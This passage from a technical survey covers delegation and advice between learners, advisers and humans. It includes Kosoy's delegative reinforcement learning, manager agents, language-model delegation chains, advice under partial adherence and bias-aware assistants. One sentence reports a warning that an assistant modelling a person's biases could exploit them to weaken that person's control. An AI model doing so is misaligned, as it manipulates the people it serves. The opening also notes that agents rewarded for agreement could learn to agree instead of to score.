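$$r_{\text{new}}=r+\tau\,S_a,$$

where $S_a$ is the action's score minus the average score, and $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five actions, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the teachers give their favourite a probability of 0.9. Choosing it then earns a bonus of $0.1\times(0.9-0.2)=0.07$, so a student that agrees with its teachers for 15 steps gains more than it would from a goal worth 1. The reported results measure wins and goals, so the bonus does not inflate them. But during training the students are no longer maximising only the team's reward, and with poor teachers they could learn to agree instead of to score.

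## A learner that hands risky decisions to an adviser

The convergence proof in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* requires agents to try every joint action in every state infinitely often. In a game, this only takes time, but a learner controlling a spacecraft or assisting in surgery can make irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a learner that can pass individual decisions to an adviser, and shows how it can learn to act well while rarely delegating.

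### Two doors

Suppose a learner stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and then back to the corridor. The other leads to a pit, where the learner stays forever and earns nothing. In each round the learner can open a door or wait, and waiting earns nothing.

No learning rule does well in both possible worlds. Until the learner opens a door, it sees the same things whichever door is safe. Let $p$ be the probability that it opens the left door first and $q$ the probability that it opens the right door first. The learner earns nothing with probability $1-p$ if the left door is safe, and with probability $1-q$ if the right door is safe. Since $p+q$ can't exceed 1, at least one of $1-p$ and $1-q$ is one half or more. In the corresponding world, the learner's regret grows by at least half a point per round, however long it plays.

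Kosoy calls a state like the pit a trap. Researchers usually avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Those who use episodes either return the learner to the start after each one or compare its reward in each episode with the most it could have earned from the state where that episode began. Under that comparison, a learner that fell into the pit in the first episode gets a perfect score in every later one, because nothing it could do in the pit would earn more.

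### Handing over one decision

Kosoy gives the learner one extra action, written $\bot$, which means "let the adviser choose". The adviser then picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the learner had picked it. The learner sees the action and the state that follows.

The learner starts with $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it.

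1. At the start of every interval of $T$ rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. In each round, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, the learner takes it.
3. If the adviser would never take it under one or more of them, the learner delegates.
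4. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the adviser's action.
5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

If the learner drops the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when no action passes.

The check works because the adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. The learner can therefore use its beliefs about the adviser even when it acts alone.

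Suppose the adviser in the corridor waits nine times out of ten and otherwise opens the safe door. The learner has two hypotheses about which door is safe. Whichever it draws, the policy is to open a door that the adviser would never open under the other hypothesis, so the learner delegates. If the adviser waits, the learner gains no information, because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. Once the adviser opens a door, the learner knows that door is safe and opens it every round from then on without help. On average, this takes ten delegations and loses 9 points in total. The adviser would keep losing an average of 0.9 points per round if it played alone.

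The adviser has taught the learner something, possibly without intending to or knowing that anyone was learning. The learner has delegated only the first use of any action that might be fatal. It still observes the rewards and does all the estimating. The adviser must already know which actions are fatal, whereas the robot that explored for a person in the assistive bandit knew nothing about the arms.

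### What the adviser must get right

To state the requirement exactly, Kosoy multiplies total discounted reward by $1-\gamma$, so that values lie between 0 and 1. Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the limit of the action value $Q(s,a)$, scaled in this way, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An adviser is $\epsilon$-sane if two things are true in every state $s$:

- It takes only actions that maximise $Q^0(s,a)$.
- With probability greater than $\epsilon$, it takes a particular action that is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

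Waiting in the corridor passes the first test because one wasted round loses only $1-\gamma$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Opening the door to the pit loses everything. The adviser that waits nine times out of ten is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier forum post, has a slightly weaker second condition. It expands the value of an action in powers of $1-\gamma$. A trap reduces the constant term, and a wasted round reduces the next term. The adviser must sometimes take an action that is optimal in both of these terms, though it may be suboptimal in later ones. For example, collecting a one-off bonus one round late loses an amount proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$. An adviser that always delayed in this way could be sane by the 2017 definition but not by the 2019 one.

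A sane adviser can still perform very poorly. A bandit has no traps, so an adviser that picks arms at random is sane, and a learner that always delegated to it would do no better than chance. The learner has to find out for itself which of the adviser's actions are good. As long as it keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action that the adviser would never take, so it can outperform the adviser only by consistently taking good actions that the adviser takes some of the time.

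The condition about traps is much more demanding because it allows no errors. Suppose the adviser opened the wrong door by accident once in a thousand rounds, and the learner's hypotheses allowed for this. Both doors would then pass the check, which only tests whether the adviser might open them, and the learner could walk into the pit. Kosoy acknowledges that the requirement is unrealistic for people. It also makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because the adviser must already be able to avoid them all.

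The 2017 version also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable. The adviser must never lead the learner into such a state, and staying out of them must lose almost nothing in the long run. The learner can then treat every corrupt state as a trap with a reward of zero.

### The regret bound and its proof

Kosoy proves that the learner's regret, scaled in the same way and averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, is at most

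$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta}}+\Big(|A|+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{n\,\eta^2}\right).$$

Here $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, $C$ is a constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ measures how much harm a non-fatal mistake can do. Each term accounts for one way of losing reward.

The first, $\eta N$, covers the risk that the learner drops the true hypothesis and so loses the guarantee of safety. The learner drops hypotheses on at most $N-1$ occasions, and each time the probability that the true hypothesis is among those dropped is at most $\eta$. To separate this risk from the others, the proof first considers an imaginary world in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the learner is about to drop it. The real and imaginary worlds differ with a probability of order $\eta N$.

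The second term covers the later loss from each interval, since the learner may end it in a worse position than an optimal player would. This loss is about $\bar t/n$ per interval. About $n/T$ intervals pass before discounting makes the rest unimportant, so the total is about $\bar t/T$.

The square-root term accounts for reward lost during intervals in which the learner follows a wrong hypothesis. If following it earns less than following the true one, the two hypotheses predict different rewards, and seeing the actual rewards helps the learner tell them apart. The learner starts with only $\ln N$ of uncertainty (the entropy of $N$ equally likely hypotheses), so it can't keep losing reward this way for long.

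The last term comes from delegation, and the argument is similar. The learner delegates a recommended action only when its hypotheses disagree about whether the adviser would take it. The adviser takes the action with probability greater than $\epsilon$ under some hypotheses and never takes it under others, and each group has a combined probability of at least $\eta$. Each delegation therefore gives the learner an expected amount of information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$. Since the total information to be gained is at most $\ln N$, the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

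Kosoy then makes $\eta$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All four terms now shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. In terms of the horizon $n$, the results are

$$\text{total regret}=O(n^{3/4}),\qquad\text{number of delegations}=O(n^{1/4}),$$

where the second holds except with a small probability that also shrinks as the horizon grows. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and the number of delegations by a factor of 10. The average regret per round falls to a tenth of what it was.

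The bound is useful only for extremely long horizons. The version that holds for each hypothesis separately contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if the constant and all the other factors were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded a trillion rounds. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning of this kind is possible, but not that it is fast. It also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the learner must know the horizon in advance to set $\eta$ and $T$.

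### When only the adviser sees the reward

Before studying the sane adviser, Kosoy studied a harder version of the problem called delegative inverse reinforcement learning. The learner sees no rewards, so it has to infer both what is dangerous and what is good from the adviser's choices. An adviser that only avoids traps doesn't provide enough information for this. Kosoy explains that the adviser's most likely choice has to be the optimal action.

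If an action's scaled value is $\ell$ below that of the best action, the adviser may take it at most $e^{-\beta\ell}$ times as often as its most likely action. The parameter $\beta$ measures how rational the adviser is, and it must grow faster than $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the horizon.

Suppose there are three buttons. One earns 1, one earns nothing, and the third is a trap. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. It delegates for a while, then always presses the button the adviser pressed most often. With a horizon of a million rounds and $\beta=100{,}000$, the adviser could press the good button only 10.5 percent more often than the useless one, wasting nearly half its rounds, because each wasted round loses just a millionth of the total value. But it could press the trap at most $e^{-100{,}000}$ times as often as the good button.

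The total regret grows like $n^{2/3}$, slightly more slowly than with a merely sane adviser, even though the learner sees less, because the adviser's choices reveal more. But the learner needs much more help. The bound on the number of delegations also grows like $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/4}$ when the learner can see rewards. Over a trillion rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is a hundred million delegations instead of a thousand. The learner now also relies on the adviser to observe the rewards, and does only the estimating itself.

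### Which environments the theorem covers

A commenter on the 2017 post, michaelcohen, argued that the result seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. If so, the theorem would not cover traps, the problem it was meant to address. The commenter quoted a line from one of the proofs, which assumes that every state is reachable from the start and discards any that aren't, and pointed out that this might leave only one state. Nobody has replied under the post.

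The objection seems mistaken, because discarding unreachable states doesn't remove traps the learner can reach. The learner in the corridor can reach the pit but can't get back, so the corridor MDP isn't ergodic, yet it meets all the theorem's conditions.

The objection has some merit, however. As long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, neither it nor the adviser ever enters a trap, so they act only in the part of the world where mistakes are recoverable. The learner never sees what a trap is like and can only infer where the traps are from what the adviser avoids. Kosoy expects the result to extend to many environments beyond finite MDPs, but not to arbitrary ones.

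### A manager that chooses who acts

Kosoy's learner hands over an action to learn from it, but most work on delegation aims to give each decision to whoever will handle it best. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) uses the example of a car that either a human or an AI can drive. Neither is always the better driver, so a third agent, the manager, decides who drives at each point.

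The two drivers share a set of states, but they can have different actions and move between the states in different ways. Each follows a fixed policy $\pi_d$. The manager faces what Fuchs and colleagues call a managed MDP, a tuple $\langle D,S,A_M,R_M,T_M,\gamma_M\rangle$ in which $D$ is the set of agents it can choose from. (They shorten this to MMDP, but it isn't a multiagent MDP in the usual sense, because only one agent acts at a time.) If the manager chooses agent $d$ in state $s$, the next state has probability

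$$T_M(s'\mid s,d)=\sum_{a}\pi_d(a\mid s)\,T_d(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the value of that choice is

$$Q^*(s,d)=\sum_{s'}T_M(s'\mid s,d)\Big[R_M(s,d,s')+\gamma\max_{d'}Q^*(s',d')\Big].$$

Because the agents never change, the manager can treat them like the actions of an ordinary MDP. Fuchs and colleagues prove that Q-learning then converges to the correct values. The manager needs only the states, its own choices and the results, so it can learn without seeing what the agents do or knowing how they decide.

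The experiments used grids where the agents moved one, two or three squares per turn and made mistakes at different rates. The manager received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and penalties for delays, collisions and each use of an agent. In one version, the penalties per use were 1, 4 and 7 for the three step sizes, so moving six squares added up to a penalty of 6 with the slowest agent and 14 with the fastest. In the other version, the penalties per use were reversed, so the totals were 42 and 2. The trained manager adapted to both versions and did better than one that chose between the agents by coin toss. That is a weak comparison, since a manager that always picked the better of the two agents might also beat a coin toss.

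Suppose a manager assigns jobs to two cleaning robots with fixed programs. The first robot succeeds at 90 percent of jobs in the kitchen and 50 percent in the garage. The second succeeds at 60 percent in the kitchen and 80 percent in the garage. If half the jobs are in each room, either robot alone succeeds 70 percent of the time. The manager raises this to 85 percent by sending each robot to the room where it does better. But if the manager breaks down, each robot is back at 70 percent, because only the manager has learned anything. If the robots could learn, the manager might even limit what they learn, since the first robot would never practice in the garage.

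The corridor with two doors shows the difference from Kosoy's model. Suppose a manager can send either the sane adviser or a novice that opens doors at random and never learns. The manager's best policy is to send the adviser every time, which earns 0.1 per round forever. Kosoy's learner, with the same adviser, ends up earning 1 per round and no longer needs help. The manager also can't safely use Q-learning to find out whom to send. The convergence proof requires it to keep trying both agents in every state, so it would eventually send the novice, who might open the wrong door.

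### Chains of delegation

In Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, the agents themselves pass tasks along. In the simplest version, agent A can act or hand the task to B, B can act or hand it to C, and C can't pass it on. The first agent that acts determines the team's action, $a_{\text{exec}}$. Each agent's reward is

$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=\alpha\,\bar R(s,a_{\text{exec}})-\beta\,C_i(a_i).$$

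The first part is the same for everyone and depends on how well the task goes. The second is the agent's own penalty, which is higher for acting than for delegating. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the two parts on the same scale.

The group is a team because it maximises the sum of these rewards. If each agent maximised only its own reward, their goals could conflict, because acting or delegating lowers only the reward of the agent that does it. Suppose both weights are 1 and either A or B can complete a task worth 1. Acting lowers A's reward by 0.5 or B's by 0.8, and delegating lowers the delegator's by 0.05. If A does the task, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1, for a total of 1.5. If A delegates it to B, A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.2, for a total of 1.15. A selfish A would therefore delegate, even though this lowers the team's total.

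Lu and colleagues also study self-interested agents. In one game, two agents take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 100. When each learned from its own rewards, neither ever helped, and both ended with nothing. Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of virtual money, which it could pay the other for help under a binding contract. The agents passed the money back and forth, helped on every turn, and earned 990 points each over 20 steps.

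In the main experiment, three language models of different strengths answered grade-school mathematics questions. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest and most expensive, was A, and two small Llama models were B and C. The theory lets each agent make its own delegation choices, but here a single trained coordinator made them all. Each episode had 32 questions, with up to three attempts at each. The return was the number of correct answers, minus 100 points per dollar spent and 1 point for each question still wrong after the third attempt.

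Lu and colleagues also tried an arrangement in which any model could pass a question to any other and several could answer at once. The table shows averages over 20 runs with made-up prices.

| Who answers | Return | Accuracy | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, with trained coordinator | 27.56 | 98.2% | $0.033 |
| Strongest model only, under chain rules | 23.90 | 97.1% | $0.063 |
| Free passing, with trained coordinator | 25.20 | 96.1% | $0.043 |
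| Strongest model only, under free-passing rules | 23.31 | 97.1% | $0.068 |

In the chain, lower costs account for about 3.0 of the 3.7 points gained over the strongest model alone. The rest comes from slightly higher accuracy, which is surprising because the team gave most questions to a weaker model. The likely reason is that each model's answers were recorded in advance, so asking the strongest model again would only repeat its wrong answer, while the coordinator could try a different model. The coordinator could also use stored labels to check whether an attempt had failed, but it wouldn't have these labels for new questions.

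Giving the team more freedom to delegate made it perform worse. The coordinator for free passing had to learn about 189 combinations of choices, compared with three for the chain coordinator. On the same questions, the trained chain coordinator scored 28.70 at little more than half the cost.

As with the cleaning robots, only the coordinator learned. The three models were frozen throughout, so a small model that passed on a hard question was no better at answering the next one like it.

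## Recommending to a decision maker who may not follow

The coordinator that passed mathematics questions among three language models could count on each of them to answer when asked, but people are less reliable about following recommendations. In one field experiment, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 percent of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8 percent. In the long run, as few as half of patients with chronic illnesses follow their treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) cite these figures in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* and ask whether an adviser should give different advice if it expects people to ignore some of it.

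### Following only some of the advice

In their model, the decision maker has a default policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which is what they would do without advice. In each round they follow the adviser's recommendation $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise act by default. The policy that actually results is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

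Suppose a doctor can give a patient a standard treatment, worth 4, or a new drug. The new drug is worth 10 if the doctor raises the dose a week later, and −10 if not. By default, the doctor gives the standard treatment and never raises the dose of the new drug. An adviser that expects full adherence recommends the new drug and then the higher dose. But once the patient is taking the drug, the plan is worth

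$$10\theta-10(1-\theta)=20\theta-10,$$

which is more than 4 only if $\theta$ is above 0.7.

The doctor may also ignore the first recommendation, in which case the patient gets the standard treatment. Recommending the new drug is therefore worth $4+\theta(20\theta-14)$, and the threshold is still 0.7.

| Adherence level | Recommending the new drug | Recommending the standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
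| 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 1.55 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7.60 | 4 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 4 |

A doctor who follows about a third of these recommendations does much worse than one who follows none. The adviser leads the doctor into an unfamiliar situation, where the doctor's usual habits are harmful.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this kind of loss has no limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount $M$, they construct an MDP where an adviser that assumes full adherence makes the result at least $M$ worse than the default. The recommended route there gives a single bonus of 0.1, but passes through a state where the default action leads to a reward of −1 in every later round instead of 1. Those later rounds matter more as the discount factor approaches 1, but the bonus stays small. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, the recommended route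 earns 0.55 if followed fully but only 0.27 if followed about half the time, compared with 0.5 for the default.

It is easy to correct for this if the adviser knows $\theta$ and the default policy. The adviser replaces the transition probabilities with

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\theta\,P(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a'),$$

and changes the rewards in the same way. It then solves this modified MDP like any other. The resulting advice never does worse than the default, and its value never falls as adherence rises. To see why, compare decision makers who follow 80 and 90 percent of recommendations. The adviser can get the same behaviour from both by recommending the default action to the more compliant one a ninth of the time.

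If actions don't affect the next state, as in a bandit or a series of unrelated patients, the adviser should recommend the best action each time, however often the decision maker follows the advice. In other problems, the loss from ignoring adherence depends heavily on the decision maker's default, meaning what they do when they don't follow the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out. An adviser that assumed full adherence lost up to 13.3 percent of the achievable return when the default was never to repair the machine, but at most 4.0 percent when the default was to repair it after it broke. In a simplified medical problem, the largest loss was 6.5 percent when the doctor's default was always a low dose, 1.0 percent for a medium dose and almost nothing for a high one.

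### Finding out how often someone follows

The adviser doesn't need to know the adherence level $\theta$ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if $\theta$ lies in a range, the advice with the best guaranteed result is what would be best at the bottom of the range. If the doctor's adherence is between 0.75 and 0.9, the adviser should recommend the new drug, which is worth at least 4.75. If it could be as low as 0.6, the cautious choice is to recommend the standard treatment.

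An adviser could estimate $\theta$ by counting how often the decision maker follows it, but it learns only from cases where it recommends something other than the default. If the doctor gives the standard treatment after the adviser recommends it, the adviser can't tell whether the recommendation made a difference. An adviser that starts with a low estimate of $\theta$ may therefore keep recommending the standard treatment and never discover that the doctor would have followed better advice. A greedy learner makes a similar mistake when it abandons a good arm after early bad luck.

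Estimating $\theta$ also requires many informative cases. If the doctor followed 16 of 20 such recommendations, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.98, which is too wide to settle whether $\theta$ is above 0.7. If the doctor followed 80 of 100, it would run from 0.72 to 0.88. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave for future work an algorithm that learns adherence, and note that trust can rise or fall as people see more of the advice.

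A single average adherence level can also be misleading. The calculation for the doctor assumes that the chance of following the second step doesn't depend on whether the doctor followed the first. Suppose instead that the doctor decides once per patient whether to trust the adviser, and then follows either both steps or neither. Recommending the new drug is then worth $10\theta+4(1-\theta)$, which is better than the standard treatment at any adherence level above zero. The adviser therefore needs to know how often doctors who start the new drug go on to raise the dose.

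The advice in this model directs the doctor's choices, but the doctor learns nothing because the default policy is fixed. Without the adviser, the doctor would go back to the standard treatment, however many patients had done well on the new drug.

Ignoring advice can also help when the advice is flawed. In a variant of the construction with the bonus, the default action in the unfamiliar state is better than the recommended one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the team earns 0.50 if the decision maker never follows the adviser, 0.55 if they always do, and 0.78 if they follow about half the time. Following about half the time earns more because the team can take the route the adviser finds and still use the decision maker's better action along it. Ignoring advice can't help when the recommended policy is optimal, but an adviser that doesn't know the goal will often recommend a worse one.

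### An assistant that knows neither the goal nor the biases

An architect designing a house for a new client has a sense of what would be good, but can't write it down as a reward function. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an assistant for such an agent. The assistant knows the possible states and actions and how actions change the state. It doesn't know the agent's reward function, described by parameters $\omega$, or the biases that affect the agent's choices, described by parameters $\phi$. It has to learn both while helping, within a single episode.

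In each round the assistant suggests an action $a'$, and the agent then chooses an action $a$, which may be different. For the assistant, the next state therefore has probability

$$P_{\omega,\phi}(s'\mid s,a')=\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s,a';\omega,\phi)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the assistant's model of how the agent responds to advice. The assistant's aim is to maximise the agent's reward, even though it doesn't know what that reward is.

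The agent in this model first picks an action of its own, usually one it values highly. It then compares that action with the suggestion and switches with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]}}.$$

$\hat Q$ is the value the agent assigns to an action, and a higher $\beta$ makes the comparison more reliable. If $\beta$ is 20, the agent accepts a suggestion that looks better by 0.1 about 88 percent of the time, and one that looks worse by 0.1 about 12 percent of the time. Adherence therefore depends on the advice, whereas the doctor's adherence was a fixed number. But an agent with a wrong model of the world, like the nervous driver, can mistake good advice for bad.

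A refusal can have more than one explanation. Suppose someone planning a day out rejects an art museum across town. They may dislike art, or they may refuse to consider anything far from their current route. If each is equally likely to be true or false, and the person accepts only if neither applies, the rejection lowers the probability that they like art from one half to one third. An assistant that accounts for only the first explanation would conclude that they dislike art. One that accounts for both could suggest a gallery close to the route. If the person accepts, that shows they like art and that distance was the problem, and the assistant can then lead them to the museum through a series of short detours.

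### Planning advice by simulation

To choose its advice, the assistant builds a tree of possible suggestions and responses. De Peuter and Kaski adapt an existing method, Monte Carlo tree search, to an unknown reward function and unknown biases:

1. The assistant draws a reward function and a set of biases at random from its current beliefs.
2. It simulates giving advice to an agent with those characteristics. At each point it favours suggestions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
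3. It scores the result with the reward function it drew, and updates the average for every suggestion it made along the way.
4. After hundreds of thousands of simulations, it gives the real agent the suggestion with the highest average.

Simulated agents who respond differently end up on different branches. The branch that follows a simulated refusal contains mostly agents who were likely to refuse, so the advice planned there already reflects what the assistant would have learned from the refusal. The estimated value of a suggestion can therefore include the value of the information it will provide. The method needs a lot of computing, and an average run of the day-trip experiment used about ten hours of processor time.

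### Day trips and inventories

In that experiment, a simulated agent chose from 100 places to visit within 12 hours, including walking time. The value of a trip depended on the agent's interest in 20 topics and on how much it was willing to spend. About half the agents had an anchoring bias and refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route.

De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with several kinds of automation. One program observed the agent planning alone, inferred the agent's preferences, and then planned the rest of the trip. Another asked the agent to choose between pairs of trips before taking over. A third made decisions by default but could hand one back to the agent whenever the program was uncertain. They also tested a hybrid assistant that could give advice or change the trip directly.

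They measured the value of the trip against the number of times the agent had to act or answer a question. Over 75 runs, advice alone was significantly better than no help and all the automated methods from 18 interactions onwards. The hybrid was better from 8 onwards. Advice starts slowly because the agent has to add every place itself. In a version where no agent had the anchoring bias, advice was ahead after 9 interactions, and being able to make direct changes gave no significant advantage.

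Modelling the bias also helped. After two interactions, the assistant could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether an agent was anchored. Versions that assumed every agent was anchored, or that none was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions.

In the other experiment, the agent managed the stock of three products for 50 rounds. Unsold goods incurred storage costs, and running out drove customers away. The agent planned with a single guess of future demand. Optimistic agents guessed too high, and pessimistic agents guessed too low. The table shows the average discounted reward over 20 runs.

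| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 123.7 |
| Program, which can hand decisions back | 163.1 |
| Program, after watching the agent for 10 rounds | 165.6 |
| Agent with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 |
| Agent with advice | 185.5 |
| Program that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice closed 97 percent of the gap between the unassisted agent and a program that knew the true reward function. An assistant that wrongly assumed the agent had no bias earned 175.5. The program that could hand decisions back never did.

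### When a veto is worth having

The assistant's estimates of the reward function were only slightly more accurate than those of the automated methods. De Peuter and Kaski attribute most of the assistant's advantage to the agent's ability to refuse. In the day-trip experiment, every method became confident in reward estimates that were still wrong, because they considered only a limited set of candidate reward functions. An automated method that acts on a wrong estimate makes the trip worse, but an agent will usually ignore a bad suggestion from the assistant.

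For example, suppose an assistant's ideas improve a design by 3 points 80 percent of the time and make it 10 points worse the rest of the time. If the assistant carries them out itself, each idea improves the design by an average of $2.4-2=0.4$ points. If it recommends them instead, and the agent accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones, the average is $0.9\times2.4-0.1\times2=1.96$ points. On average, the agent's refusals lose 0.24 points of improvement per idea but prevent 1.8 points of damage.

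Automation is better if the effort of reviewing each idea outweighs the 1.56-point difference, or if the agent judges ideas poorly. An agent that accepted only 10 percent of the good ideas, perhaps because of an anchoring bias, would reduce the value of each to 0.04 points. In the inventory experiment, automating immediately without consulting the agent worked best when the agent could spare little effort. The hybrid did best when the agent took part in at least 19 interactions but stopped before the end of the episode. Advice alone was best only if the agent took part in all 50 rounds.

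The agent's veto offers much less protection if a bias makes the agent accept bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control. Their results depend on simulated agents that respond much as the assistant expects. They did not test an assistant with the wrong model of how its partner responds, an error that did great harm in the assistive bandit.

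These agents don't learn either. A person whom an assistant steered to a distant museum might consider places farther away on their next trip, but the simulated agent has a fixed policy and would refuse again. The assistant learns about the agent, and the trip or stockroom ends up in a better state, so the benefit is a world gain rather than a memory gain.

### Reminders

If the recipient's main weakness is forgetfulness, advice can act directly on memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that makes the best use of an unreliable memory. The agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward if it then walks to the arm of the T with the same object. At every step, each stored observation of the object has a fixed probability of disappearing.

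An agent with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With a forgetting probability of 0.4, it learns to look several times before leaving. A single observation survives three steps with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22 percent, but at least one of three equally old observations survives with probability 52 percent. With a forgetting probability of 0.7, the agent sometimes sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. An agent that forgets everything immediately guesses without looking.

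An assistant can use this behaviour to estimate how forgetful the agent is. It keeps a set of possible forgetting probabilities and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the agent now remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made that action likely. When Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, the average error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps.

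The assistant knows where the goal is. It can stay silent without penalty, remind the agent of something it saw earlier, which incurs a small penalty, or suggest an action, which incurs a larger one. The agent always believes a reminder, which restores the lost observation. It accepts a suggested action only when it is very unsure what to do, and the suggestion leaves its memory unchanged.

After training, the assistant rarely helped agents with a forgetting probability of 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful agents both reminders and suggested actions, with the reminders usually coming just before the turn at the top of the maze. It relied more on suggesting actions to the most forgetful agents because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, they would forget a reminder almost at once. Another reason follows from the model at the extreme, where an agent that never looks in the room has seen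 nothing that the assistant could remind it of. The paper describes what help the assistant gave and when, but not how much the help increased the reward.

A reminder teaches the agent only temporarily, because the agent can forget the restored observation again like any other. The reminder also does not make the agent less forgetful in the next maze. A suggested action directs the agent without teaching it.

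*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) also penalises intervention, but its manager chooses who acts instead of giving advice. The manager steps in when the acting agent gets too close to a dangerous square on a grid. A successful run earns $1-\tanh(\nu\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the number of interventions and $\nu$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\nu$ is 0.1, success earns 0.90 after one intervention and only 0.24 after ten. The manager therefore learns to pick agents that are unlikely to need replacing, but the agents don't become safer.

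### Proposing, accepting and carrying out

In all these models, the formula for the next state combines how the recipient responds to advice with how the resulting action changes the world. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates the two. One agent proposes an action, another evaluates it, and only then does an action take place.

The state includes the interaction context, which is how control is divided between the person and the machine and how much attention is available. A function maps the two agents' moves and this context to a type of interaction, or rejects the combination as invalid. Each type has its own rule for turning a proposal into an action. For example, when a robot suggests crossing a bridge, an attentive person can accept or refuse, but a distracted person may not hear the suggestion and so trigger a fallback.

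Shekhar and colleagues distinguish advice, which a person is free to ignore, from a request for authorisation, which the robot needs before it acts. This difference can change a proposal's value. Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 10, the person's own route is worth 4, and the person accepts half the time. As advice, the proposal is worth 7, because a person who refuses takes their own route. As a request for authorisation, it is worth only 5 if the robot has to stay where it is after a refusal and staying is worth 0.

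Including attention in the state also lets the planner decide when the robot should give advice. If a distracted person would accept the advice only 10 percent of the time, giving it now is worth 4.6. If the person will be attentive in the next round and accept it 90 percent of the time, giving it then is worth 9.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth about 8.5 now, so the robot should wait.

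Separating the rule for accepting proposals from the model of the environment lets a designer change the rule without rewriting the model, and use one rule for many different actions. It doesn't let planners solve any new problems. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the result is still an ordinary MDP, and acknowledge that a sufficiently detailed transition model could represent the same things. The framework also assumes that the context is observable, so it doesn't yet cover hidden biases or forgotten observations. Nor does the state explicitly include what the person has learned from earlier proposals. To represent teaching, a designer would have to add the person's memory to the state and specify how accepting or refusing a proposal changes it.

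## People who learn with a suggesting agent

De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers accept or refuse a suggestion and then carry on as before. Real people can also refuse a suggestion and act on it later. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found signs of this when people played a bandit while an algorithm suggested arms.

Fifty-two people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each game had six slot machines and lasted 30 pulls. Each pull paid 0 to 4 points, with fixed odds that differed between machines. Everyone played alone and with each of four algorithms, in varying order, and could earn a bonus of up to $1 based on their average payout.

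In an assisted game, each round went as follows.

1. The person named the machine they wanted to play.
2. The screen highlighted the algorithm's choice.
3. The person played any machine they liked.
4. The algorithm used the result for its next suggestion.

Only the person can pull arms here, unlike in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, where the robot pulled them. The person therefore does all the exploring, while the person and the agent both keep estimates.

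### Four algorithms and their teams

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, tries every machine once. After that, on pull $n$, it picks the machine with the highest

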